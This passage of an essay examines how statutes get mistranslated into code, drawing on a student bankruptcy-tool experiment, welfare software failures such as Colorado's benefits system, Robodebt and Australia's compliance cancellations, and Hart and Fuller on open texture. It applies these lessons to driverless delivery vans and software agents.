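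Thirteen of the 15 tools got the clear part wrong. Some teams concluded that fraudsters could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One pair said this "doesn't seem right", but followed the wording as they understood it. Others believed that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, so their tools stopped there without asking about other debts.

The law students made no measurable difference to this result. Five of the six mixed teams produced the wrong structure, compared with eight of the nine teams without a law student. Having a law student on the team therefore did not guarantee a correct structure, but the groups are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, since one more correct mixed team would have doubled that group's success rate.

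### From statute to flowchart to code

The twelfth team had a member with legal training, but its work still contained an error. A user who owes money for fraud and also has a student loan needs to know what happens to both debts. Under the statute, the fraud debt remains, and so does the student loan unless keeping it would cause undue hardship.

The law student first explained aloud that if the answer to question one was yes, the section applied and "we're done". The computer scientist repeated this as "yes" leading on to question two, and the law student corrected him. But the computer scientist's version was closer to the law. A correct tool would go on to question two, because a person with one kind of debt may also have another.

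To prevent further confusion, the law student drew a flowchart. Each question was a box, each answer was an arrow and every path ended in advice. A user who reported a fraud debt reached the end of the path at once, without any question about child support or student loans. In simplified form, the difference is:

```
statute:    FOR EACH debt, decide whether it survives
flowchart:  IF fraud_debt THEN "cannot be discharged", stop
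```

The law student never explained this choice, so it is unclear whether he misread the law or understood it and drew it badly. Escher and colleagues think the second explanation applies to several other teams, whose law students had stated the rule correctly in conversation.

The computer scientist then departed from the flowchart in the code as well, leaving out some messages and paths and adding others. The finished tool still did not advise users on all their debts. When the team found an error during testing, the computer scientist reran the program with slightly different answers. The error did not reappear, and he announced that everything worked. The law student accepted this, and they submitted the tool.

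In another mixed team, the law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The computer scientist replied that any fault must be in the written outline, which he had followed, and they left the tool as it was. Once a team had a diagram or outline, the programmer tended to treat it as the source and stopped consulting the statute.

### How "undue hardship" became stricter

The vague part of the extract, the phrase "undue hardship", led to different errors. None of the teams without a law student recognised it as legally ambiguous. Six of the nine copied the phrase into a question and left users to judge, including three whose members had come across the courts' main test online. Two borrowed a definition from disability law that concerns employers, and one left the exception out, so that no student loan could ever be discharged.

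All six law students saw the problem. Most American courts use the Brunner test, which asks whether repaying would leave the debtor unable to maintain a "minimal" standard of living, whether that is likely to last, and whether the debtor has made good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in two federal circuits use a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances. Five of the six mixed teams produced a test narrower than either. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", but judges have allowed debtors small pleasures such as a television or a pet.

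The students made these changes because they believed a computer needs sharp categories. Only one student refused, and his team's tool sent the user to a lawyer.

A precise rule need not be strict. The teams could have set an income threshold well above the poverty line, which would have been just as easy to code. Escher and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers investigate whether coding makes the law stricter more generally, which five teams working on one phrase cannot settle. Such a tendency would matter for driverless vehicles because overly strict rules are harder to detect than lenient ones. An operator may eventually receive a ticket if a van's loading rule is too lenient, but nobody sends a notice when the van passes lawful spaces because the rule is too strict.

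### Developers did not recognise their errors

After finishing the work, 16 of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students said they would be willing to put their tools on a public website offering legal advice. Fifteen of the computer scientists, but none of the law students, would also have let court clerks use the tools to decide cases.

The law students mostly objected that legal decisions need more nuance than a program allows, which would apply even to a correct tool. Their caution did not come from finding the mistakes. Two computer scientists also refused to let courts use their tools. Both had discussed the law at length with their partners, and one belonged to the only mixed team that got the structure right.

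Every team tested its software, but mainly to check that the program ran as intended, which a program can do while misstating the law. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. One computer scientist thought his tool would be ready for court once a lawyer had checked each of its "10 or so possible outcomes". Even that check could miss the common error, in which a user with two kinds of debt receives advice on only one, because each piece of advice may be correct on its own. The researchers found this error by testing each tool with invented debtors who had several kinds of debt.

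### Whether professionals would do better

The participants in the bankruptcy experiment were students or recent graduates, and none of the law students had studied computing. They worked together for a few hours and did not have to follow any particular testing method. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those at small charities and legal hackathons, and warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience. The rate of 13 errors in 15 is therefore a poor estimate of how often a transport ministry or a car manufacturer would make errors.

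More time alone would probably not have helped much. Every team finished within the five hours allowed, as did pilot groups with no time limit. The computer scientists spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law, compared with 31 for the law students, and one called the five hours "overkill". They stopped because they thought the job was done. The West Point programmers had two weeks and still produced very different numbers of tickets.

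Working habits look more promising. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student read court decisions aloud, asked what each program file did and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code. In the other successful team, two computer scientists disagreed about whether the kinds of debt were connected, and one of them looked it up. In both teams, one member questioned the other's understanding before the code was final. Two teams are weak evidence, but Catala's designers also found the error in France's official benefits software by reading the statute afresh.

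### What made the clear rules difficult

Many scholars hold that law is suitable for coding where it is clear. The American legal scholar Harry Surden, for example, argues that computers can model an area of law if officials have little room to reach different results. The bankruptcy experiment is consistent with this, since two teams wrote a correct program, but it shows that a rule can be suitable for coding and still be coded incorrectly most of the time. Escher and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance whether a given translation will be accurate. That seems right, though a good set of test cases can reveal a lot about its accuracy afterwards.

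The speeding and bankruptcy rules were also clear in different ways, so they need different remedies. The speed limit was a precise number, but the programmers had to decide how many offences a stretch of speeding counts as. More legal research may not settle that, so a legislature or an enforcement agency should decide and publish its decision. Shay and her colleagues recommended a written specification and rigorous testing for this reason. In the bankruptcy extract, courts agreed on the answer, but the teams had to know that each debt in a list needs a separate decision. The remedy here is for someone who knows the law to write the test cases, preferably before seeing the code.

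A parking order could produce the same mistake. Suppose one paragraph reserves the loading bay for permit holders and another bans vehicles over 7.5 tonnes. If a coder stops at the first paragraph that gives an answer, the program will let a ten-tonne lorry with a permit into the bay. The program will still give the right answer for a light van with or without a permit and for a heavy lorry without one, so only a test with a heavy lorry that has a permit will expose the error.

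## Errors in government systems that applied coded law

Welfare agencies have applied coded law to real claimants for decades, whereas the bankruptcy tools in the experiment never advised a real debtor. Courts, auditors and inquiries have examined several welfare systems that went wrong. Four of them, one American, two Australian and one British, are documented well enough to show what the law required, what the software did and how long the problem lasted. They were large public projects run by professionals, so they help to show whether errors like the students' also occur outside a laboratory.

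### Colorado's incorrect rules

In September 2004, Colorado moved food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits onto one program, the Colorado Benefits Management System. A caseworker entered the applicant's details, the program recommended a decision, and the caseworker reviewed and finalised it. According to Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between then and April 2007. Citron's main evidence is the programmers' own release notes, which describe the corrections. These are some of the rules:

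| Applicants | What the law required | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with breast or cervical cancer | Medicaid, without the limits on income and assets that were in the code | Refused patients above the limits |
| Pregnant women | Medicaid | Refused women who were "not in an approved facility" |
| People with a drug conviction | Food stamps, unless the court found misuse of food stamps | Stopped their food stamps |
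| Households with a phone bill | Deduction of the bill as an expense | Ignored the bill |
| College students working too few hours | No food stamps below 20 hours of work a week | Paid them anyway |

The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, with up to 11,000 errors a month. In a sample the state auditor examined in 2006, 72% of food stamp applications and 41% of Medicaid cases contained at least one error. These percentages include errors of any kind, so they do not measure how many applicants the coded rules harmed.

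Colorado had launched the system statewide after piloting it for only 20 days in a few counties, and the contractor had not tested the rules against policy. Residents brought a class action over delayed, reduced and terminated benefits, and the federal government sought more than ten million dollars from the state for overpaid food stamps. The Denver Post reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but the programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007.

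In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to make the program give the right answer, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. This helped applicants but left false facts in their records, which would make the original errors harder to trace.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

From 2015, the Australian government ran a scheme, commonly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. By law, the amount of an unemployment payment depended on the person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office mostly held annual figures from employers. When these did not match the income a person had declared, and the person did not supply payslips or other details, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

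Suppose the full payment is $500 a fortnight. The claimant can earn $100 without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. These rates are simplified, but the real ones worked in a similar way:

`payment = max(0, 500 − 0.5 × max(0, income − 100))`

A warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims nothing. The worker then loses the job, has no income for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full payment. The employer reports $26,000 for the year.

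| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight of the claim | $0 | $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 |
| Payment due each fortnight | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × $900 = $50 |
| Payment due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Payment received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The payment formula is the same in both columns, and the false debt comes entirely from the income the software fed into it. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so a test on steady earners would not have revealed the error. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. A claimant who alternates between $0 and $200 has an average income of $100, which is within the free allowance. If that person receives the full payment all year, the software misses an overpayment of $650.

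Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021. He put the unlawful debts at about $1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million of this. It agreed to repay that money and cancel the debts, and paid $112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million.

Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind would not comply with the legislation. Complaints drew prominent press coverage at the end of 2016. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, days before it conceded a test case brought by a claimant, Deanna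 Amato.

### When "must" became "may"

A royal commission on Robodebt concluded in July 2023 that removing people from the process was "a key factor in the harm it did". The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes this conclusion, then describes another failure that was already under way when the commission reported.

Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, Australians on unemployment payments have to attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other tasks. Those who repeatedly fail to do so enter a penalty stage, in which a third failure without a reasonable excuse leads to cancellation and the loss of four weeks' payment. Until April 2022 the statute said that the official "must" impose the penalty. An amendment changed this to "may", which gave the official discretion, a choice that the law deliberately leaves to a decision-maker.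 For example, an official could now spare someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. In simplified form:

```
before April 2022:  IF persistent_failure AND NOT reasonable_excuse THEN must cancel
after April 2022:   IF persistent_failure AND NOT reasonable_excuse THEN may cancel
the software:       IF persistent_failure AND NOT reasonable_excuse THEN cancel
```

Officials still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse, but when they recorded none, the software cancelled the payment at once, and nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a follow-up report, counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with about 16% of people using the employment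 service.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had developed the amendment. Its staff believed the new wording only reflected existing practice, so they planned no change to the software. The policy team assumed the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the amendment implied. In April 2021, Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked what removing "must" would mean and described a meeting about this and its other questions as "critically important". DEWR replied that processes would stay the same, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

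In September 2023, outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising DEWR on a separate issue. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. By then the error had lasted 27 months, almost ten of them after the lawyers' warning.

These cancellations are still suspended in late 2026. Simon Duggan, who heads DEWR, expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, after DEWR has built human decisions into the process (*Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, 2026). That would be nearly five years after the amendment. Duggan told a Senate committee that the delay was due to changes needed in software, procedures and staff training, Shepparton News reports.

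The same system also miscounted days. People whose payment was suspended were supposed to have four weeks to get back in touch with the employment service before the payment was cancelled. The software started the four weeks at the notice of the original failure instead of the later notice to reconnect, so people had two days too few. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a 'reconnection requirement' within 4 weeks* invites claims for cancellations from December 2020 to December 2025. According to an analysis reported by The Guardian, more than 300,000 people had payments cancelled unlawfully.

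DEWR's *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* (2025) responds that a large majority of people who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later, so many of them may have lost nothing. This is a reasonable point about compensation, but people who had not found work still had two days fewer than the law allowed.

### Two paydays in one month

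Universal credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, depends on earnings in a monthly assessment period. Under the regulations, wages counted in the period when a person received them, and the software took the figures from employers' reports to the tax authority. Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers received their monthly wages close to the date when one period ended and the next began. If payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, their employers paid early, so two months' wages were counted in one period and none in the next.

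This cost them money because a parent could earn a certain amount each month, the work allowance, before earnings reduced the benefit. Suppose the allowance is £200, each further pound of earnings reduces the benefit by 63 pence, and a parent with a maximum award of £1,000 earns £800 a month:

| | First period | Second period | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payday in each period | 0.63 × (£800 − £200) = £378 | £378 | £756 |
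| Both paydays in the first period | 0.63 × (£1,600 − £200) = £882 | £0 | £882 |

The parent loses £126 because the second month's allowance goes unused, and this happens again whenever two paydays fall in one period. The double payday also makes the benefit swing from £118 one month to £1,000 the next, so it is hard to plan for rent and bills.

The High Court ruled for the four women in January 2019 because it found that the department had misread the regulations. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted the department's reading but held that the minister's refusal to make an exception for this situation was irrational. The problem potentially affected tens of thousands of claimants. In November 2020, more than seven years after the first universal credit claims, the government amended the regulations so that officials could move a wage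 payment into another period.

The code in *Johnson* followed the regulations, so the case did not involve a translation error, and a lawyer who compared the two would have found them consistent. The rule's effect on people with a particular payday exposed the problem.

### Five kinds of error

The other three cases, together with some smaller ones, suggest five kinds of error in operation. Each has an equivalent for the van and the loading bay:

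| Error | Government example | Loading-bay example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented rule | Colorado's income limit for cancer patients | The van applies the weekday restriction on Saturdays |
| Omitted rule | Colorado's missing work requirement for students | The code leaves out the ban on heavy vehicles |
| Outdated rule | "Must cancel" after April 2022 | The van uses last year's hours |
| Substituted fact | An annual average in place of fortnightly income | The van treats a permit issued in January as proof that it is valid today |
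| Removed discretion | Cancellation without considering the person's circumstances | The code rejects a stop that the order lets an official approve |

Escher and colleagues report that Colorado's system asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term that appears in no statute or administrative guidance. Omitting a rule can be as damaging as inventing one if the software is the only way to apply. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, and eligibility workers could not override the form. Citron explains that the missing option therefore amounted to a refusal that violated state law.

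A reviewer can find invented, omitted and outdated rules by comparing the code with the current statute, and isomorphic code makes this easier. The comparison is less useful for finding substituted facts. Robodebt's payment formula could have matched the statute exactly and still produced wrong debts. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), by Citron and Ryan Calo, describes a similar failure in Arkansas, where an algorithm replaced nurses' visits to disabled people at home. The system reduced an amputee's care because the person had "no foot problems". To find such errors, the reviewer has to check where each input comes from and whether it represents the fact the law refers to.

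The unlawful Australian cancellations belong in two rows of the table because the code was out of date and lacked a discretion. Correcting an outdated number can be a quick edit, but restoring a discretion requires a person with the time, training and information to exercise it, which is largely why DEWR needs until 2027.

Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that coded law tends to remove such choices because it merges enactment, interpretation and application into a single step. Officials and courts interpret a written law later, when they apply it to a particular case, and people can contest their interpretation. Hildebrandt's argument describes the Australian software well, but a different design could have kept the steps separate. In Florida, the program continued only after a worker had interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided whether the circumstances amounted to "hardship"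 and entered the answer. Whether the law permits a computer to exercise discretion itself is a separate question.

### How the errors came to light

Claimants played a large part in exposing the problems in Colorado, Robodebt and universal credit. They knew when money had stopped or a demand had arrived, and they had a strong reason to object. Their complaints still took effect slowly, because the people who could change the software often did not listen. For two years, Colorado's benefits website directed people who needed emergency help to a telephone menu with nine options, none of which covered food stamps or Medicaid.

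The unlawful Australian cancellations show a weakness in relying on complaints to find errors. All 964 people lost their income, but it was outside lawyers who raised the error. A person whose payment stopped could tell that an official had rejected their excuse, but not easily that the official had skipped a required step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Services Australia's letters did not explain penalty decisions adequately, which made the skipped step harder to notice.

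Complaints are also less likely to reveal errors that benefit the recipient. A student who receives food stamps unlawfully has little reason to report it and may not know that anything is wrong. Colorado's overpayments came under scrutiny partly because the federal government was paying for them.

Routine checks failed for a different reason. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules before each release, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that the tests compared the system with the legislation. Services Australia had a procedure for finding decisions that the law did not support, but both agencies assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so the procedure was unlikely to flag it. The Ombudsman's guidance recommends starting each test from the legislation and repeating it whenever someone modifies the system. A change in the law should also trigger a test,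 because an amendment may not prompt anyone to modify the system.

Human review at the end of the process also provided little protection. Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas finalised the decisions that their systems recommended, and many were still wrong. Citron attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for contrary information. Busy caseworkers were also unlikely to know every rule well enough to notice a false one.

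### Errors that nobody complains about

Whether conclusions about benefits systems also apply to autonomous agents depends on who would notice a mistake. If the van's code wrongly extends the permit rule to Saturdays, the van misses lawful stops and nobody complains. The operator might see slightly longer delivery times, but would have no particular reason to blame the law.

A rule that is unobservable to the van is often unobservable to victims and bystanders too. If an error lets the van stop unlawfully, a permit holder may find the bay full. That person cannot see whether the van has a permit and, with the sign missing, may not know the hours either.

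Some breaches will still draw complaints. For example, someone who receives unlawful marketing from a software agent can object and has the message as evidence. Complaints are least likely to reveal errors when an agent refuses a lawful action or commits a breach that harms nobody in particular, such as flying a drone through a restricted zone over an empty field. Citron similarly warned in 2008 that government software errors with less dramatic results than Colorado's might be more dangerous because nobody would find and fix them.

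Operators therefore need to find errors without waiting for objections. They can draw stops at random from the van's logs and have someone check each against the council's order and the permit register. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 independent stops would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean sample of that size is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. The reviewer also has to sample occasions when the van decided against stopping, because a log of completed stops does not show the legal stops that an overly strict rule prevented.

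Random samples often miss rare combinations, such as the heavy lorry with a permit, so the operator needs to invent cases to test them. A 2007 review of the Texas benefits system used only six test cases for food stamps and found incorrect decisions in four of them. This result is weak evidence of the error rate among real applicants, but it was enough to show that something was seriously wrong.

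### Manual errors and the case for coded rules

None of the four cases shows that software makes more mistakes than staff. Showing this would require both to decide the same claims, and the inquiries did not set out to make that comparison. Colorado's 72% has no comparable figure for caseworkers deciding the same applications by hand.

There is also plenty of evidence that people err. In the Australian framework, private employment companies do much of the decision-making, and their staff judge whether a job seeker had a valid reason for missing an appointment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that government officials overturned these decisions at a high rate. Many job seekers turned out to be unable to meet the requirements the companies had set. Staff can also create unofficial rules. Citron cites Evelyn Brodkin's research on welfare offices, where frontline workers develop routines that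 become policy in practice when the official policy is ambiguous or contradictory.

Manual work also causes delays. A claimant who waits months for a correct decision may be no better off than one who gets a wrong decision and appeals. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, argues that understaffed agencies do not have to choose between a "dysfunctional status quo" and reckless automation, and that careful modernisation could preserve fair procedure.

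One advantage of coded rules over staff routines is that people can inspect them. Citron could list Colorado's incorrect rules, the provisions they breached and the dates of their correction because the programmers had recorded them. Compiling such a list for the habits of caseworkers in 64 counties would be far harder. In Australia, the consulting firm Deloitte examined the compliance software, its logic and the relevant legislation for DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The firm concluded that the logic did not match the law's intent and that it could not vouch for the system's decisions. Deloitte later corrected some wrong references in the review, but DEWR has acted on the review's recommendations.

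This advantage exists only if somebody keeps the necessary records and lets reviewers see them. Colorado's release notes documented the rules, but neither its system nor the one in Texas recorded the facts and rules behind each decision. To audit a van's stops, an operator needs to store the version of the order, the inputs and the verdict each time.

Uniform errors are also easier to trace than scattered ones. Once DEWR understood that the software had skipped the discretionary decision, it could identify all 985 affected cancellations, whereas finding a mistake that officials make only sometimes requires rechecking every file. Repairing the harm was harder. By December 2025, DEWR had reviewed the cases and recommended immediate compensation in 651 of them. It expected many of the other people to find old documents to support a claim, which the ombudsman considered unfair because the government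 had made the error. The files could not show which of these people would have kept their payments, because no official had ever made that decision.

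## Vague terms, discretion and unwritten exceptions

The Australian cancellations were unlawful because the statute called for a choice that no official made. Coders often confuse a missing choice with an unclear word and put both down to vagueness, along with two other difficulties. Suppose the council replaces the permit rule for the loading bay with a new order. Vehicles may stop there only for as long as is "reasonably necessary" to unload, and the parking manager may authorise longer stays. Four different things can now keep a program from reaching the right answer:

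| Difficulty | Loading-bay example |
|---|---|
| Vague wording | No particular minute marks the point at which a stay stops being "reasonably necessary" |
| Open texture | A six-wheeled delivery robot enters the bay, and nobody has decided whether it is a "vehicle" |
| Discretion | The manager may or may not allow an hour for a piano |
| Unwritten exception | A van stays after unloading because a paramedic is treating someone in front of it |

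Defining "reasonably necessary" as ten minutes would remove the vagueness, but the van would still lack information on whether the manager had approved the hour for the piano.

Open texture is hard to spot because it can affect a word that looked exact. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton et al., 2024) mentions a Texas motorway lane reserved for cars with at least two people in them. A programmer would have coded that rule as `occupants ≥ 2` without hesitation. Soon after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, a pregnant woman driving alone got a ticket for using the lane and contested it on the ground that her unborn child now counted as the second person.

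### Hart's vehicle and Fuller's truck

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are debatable. Hart called the clear applications the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. In the penumbra the words do not settle the matter, so a judge has to decide what the rule ought to cover. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart was answering the legal realists, who stressed how uncertain law is. Hart thought they focused on difficult appeals and overlooked the many occasions when a rule applies without dispute.

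Hart's distinction suggests that a coder could program the core and refer the penumbra to a person. His American critic Lon Fuller denied that words alone could fix even the core. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is doubtful whether the rule against vehicles should keep it out. Fuller argued that a noisy car is an easy case only because it would defeat any plausible purpose of the rule, such as quiet or pedestrian safety.

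Another of Fuller's examples, a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station, poses a harder problem for machines. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and evidently expects the answer to be no. On that view, a robot that applied the statute literally would get both cases wrong, even if it could detect sleep without error.

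Driverless cars raise this problem in practice. Rule 161 of the British Highway Code tells drivers to use all mirrors effectively throughout the journey. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) ask whether an autonomous car needs mirrors, since its sensors can cover the area behind it directly. If the purpose of the rule is awareness of other traffic, the sensors achieve it. But the purpose of a rule does not always settle how to apply it. The driver must currently make sure that children wear seat belts, and the obvious purpose of that duty does not settle whether a driverless car should stay stationary when a child is unbelted or an adult passenger should take over the duty. McLachlan and colleagues regard this as a choice for legislators.

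Schauer reads Hart and Fuller as disagreeing fundamentally about how formal law should be, and argues that legal systems can differ on this. Literal code will usually match the decisions of judges who follow the wording even when the result is silly. If judges look to the law's purpose, the same code can fail in cases that seemed clear. A coder therefore needs to know how the courts interpret the law as well as its text.

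### How much of traffic law is vague

Drivers have to coordinate at speed, so traffic law is more precise than most law. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, classified the Chinese traffic regulations and found that 25 of the 49 articles in the relevant chapter concern driving motor vehicles. Of these, 11 restrict speed, 3 restrict distance, 12 regulate actions and 4 concern right of way, with some articles counted more than once. The articles on actions cover eight types of action, including stopping, reversing and overtaking. Only the duty to "not hinder" others is fuzzy and not defined further. "Stop" and "turn around" are clear in all situations, and the rest are clear only in some.

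A count like this understates how much the vague duties matter. Dutch law has many concrete rules, but it also has one general ban on causing danger or impeding traffic that applies to every manoeuvre. The ban covers dangerous behaviour that no concrete rule mentions, and it can override a concrete rule when following that rule would be dangerous.

Car makers have had little to do with these duties until now. McLachlan and colleagues observe that two sets of rules developed for cars. Detailed technical standards tell manufacturers how to build brakes, and engineers can apply them with little interpretation. Drivers must brake with "due care and attention", which requires knowledge of the physical and social world. McLachlan and colleagues call the gap between these two sets of rules the "semantic normative gap". A car can meet every technical standard and still drive unlawfully. When a car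 has no human driver, the manufacturer has to deal with the vague duties as well.

### Measuring open texture

Guitton and colleagues tried to find out how much of a law is open-textured and whether lawyers agree about it. They used the term broadly, to include vagueness, ambiguity and contested concepts such as justice. In the main experiment, 20 law students worked in pairs. Each student read about 5,000 words from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and two European data protection laws, and listed the open-textured words. Each student then said which words on their partner's list they accepted.

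The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

`κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

The correction matters because readers flag few of the words in a statute. If two readers each flag 7% of the words at random, they will agree on about 87% of them, mostly ones that neither flagged. Observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of only 0.23.

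Average kappa was 0.24 when the students worked independently and 0.70 after they had seen each other's lists. The article's abstract gives the higher figure, but that figure partly measures willingness to accept a colleague's suggestion. Guitton and colleagues reply that the students gave similar reasons for flagging words in both rounds, so they were probably not agreeing at random. They cite t-tests with p-values below 0.01 as support, but such values would ordinarily be evidence that the two rounds differed. The low figure of 0.24 is more relevant to a coder working alone.

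The main experiment flagged 65.9% of the clauses in the four laws, and a shorter exercise with four readers flagged 59.9%, mostly the same clauses. But the share depends heavily on how many people have to agree. For the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it was 48% when both members of a pair had to flag a word independently and would have been 74.8% if one reader had been enough. Guitton and colleagues also chose laws that they expected to be rich in open texture, so these percentages are weak evidence about parking orders. A flagged word also doesn't make a whole clause impossible to code. The new loading-bay order contains "reasonably necessary", but its location and the words "to unload" are easy enough to encode.

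### Replacing a vague duty with a number

The simplest way to code a vague term is to pick a threshold. Yu and colleagues do this for Chinese traffic law. They write the rules in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to ordinary logic, and test them on recorded driving from Chinese motorways and intersections. A coded version of "not hinder" for a lane change might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

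`changes_lane → G[0, 3 s] (braking_behind ≤ 2 m/s²)`

The operator G means "throughout the interval". The formula requires that for three seconds after the van changes lanes, the vehicle behind never has to brake harder than 2 m/s².

The law specifies neither the three seconds nor the 2 m/s², so someone has to justify both figures. Yu and colleagues discuss their thresholds in light of how the drivers in the recordings behaved. This keeps the figures realistic but treats common practice as a guide to what is lawful, and drivers commonly cut in too close. The van must also decide before the three seconds have passed. It can predict how the driver behind will react, but Yu and colleagues warn that monitoring based on predictions is unstable, and they chose to check the vehicle's own planned actions instead.

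A manufacturer can comply with a vague term without knowing its full meaning by choosing a cautious number that would satisfy almost any judge, but caution about one duty can breach another. *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law* (Prakken, 2016) describes a Google car that the Californian police stopped for driving too slowly. For safety, Google had capped its cars at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, and this one was doing 24 mph with a queue behind it. Californian law forbids driving so slowly as to impede the "normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the low speed is necessary for safety. The cap kept the car within the speed limit but made it risk breaching this vaguer rule.

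Choosing the threshold means interpreting the law, whoever does it. *Legal Compliance and the Open Texture of Law* (Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the EU's AI Act. Organisations have to interpret a vague law before they can design any mechanism for complying with it, and have to plan while the interpretation is still uncertain.

### Asking someone to judge

Many legal programs avoid choosing a number for a vague term by asking the user whether the term applies, as some bankruptcy tools did when they asked debtors whether they faced "undue hardship." This is easy to program, but it leaves the hardest question to a person who may not know the legal test.

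CRLP, the Jersey drafting project, prefers to treat a judgment as another input to the code. In its example, the code records that a jury will acquit if it accepts that the defendant used reasonable force and will convict otherwise. The program identifies the question that someone must answer and works out what follows from each answer. But an agent needs the answer before it acts, and no jury is available then to provide it.

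Prakken argues that rule-based systems succeed in public administration because officials first put the facts into legal terms and can override the result. He doubts that the same techniques will work for autonomous systems, which often have nobody to do either job. Speed also limits remote supervision. A van at 30 mph travels about 270 metres in the 20 seconds a supervisor might need to look at the camera feed and reply.

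Software agents usually have more time. An agent that is unsure whether a marketing email is lawful can hold it for an hour while it asks its user. But an agent that handles thousands of emails could send its user hundreds of these questions, and a user who approves every email without reading it is not exercising judgment.

Discretion is easier to accommodate here than vagueness, provided the official exercises it in advance. If the parking manager records each authorised stay in a register, the manager's decision becomes an ordinary fact, which the van cannot observe but can look up.

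When nobody can answer, the agent can stop and refer the matter to a person. This is safest when the law allows the agent to do nothing. At the loading bay, stopping to ask causes little trouble because the van can park elsewhere. In moving traffic, it can be dangerous or unlawful because a stationary van may hinder others.

### Inferring the answer from past cases

Judges often interpret a vague term by comparing new facts with old decisions, and a program can try to do the same. Prakken gives the example of a statistical model that predicts whether a job offer counts as "suitable employment". A Dutch claimant who turns down a suitable job should lose part of their unemployment benefit.

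According to Prakken, such models need a known and stable set of relevant factors, many decided cases, and mostly consistent decisions. Few legal questions meet all these conditions. Dutch judgments on collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, for example, vary too much to yield clear rules on when an accident was beyond the driver's control.

Decided cases are also unrepresentative. Schauer quotes the legal realist Karl Llewellyn, who said that litigated disputes relate to ordinary ones "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". A van needs a standard for reasonable driving in everyday conditions, such as a wet day in a shopping street, but court reports mostly describe days when something went badly wrong or disputes that the parties could not settle. Recordings of everyday driving fill this gap, but they don't show whether a court would accept the way people drive.

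Models may also be weakest where the agent most needs help. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) examines software that looks for implicit citations of legal provisions in French court decisions. The software tended to fail on the same cases that divided the legal experts. These cases may be ambiguous, which would fit Hart's account of open texture, but the paper does not prove this explanation. It recommends using the software to rank candidates for people to review. This is useful in an office, where people have time to review them, but not for an agent that must act immediately at a junction.

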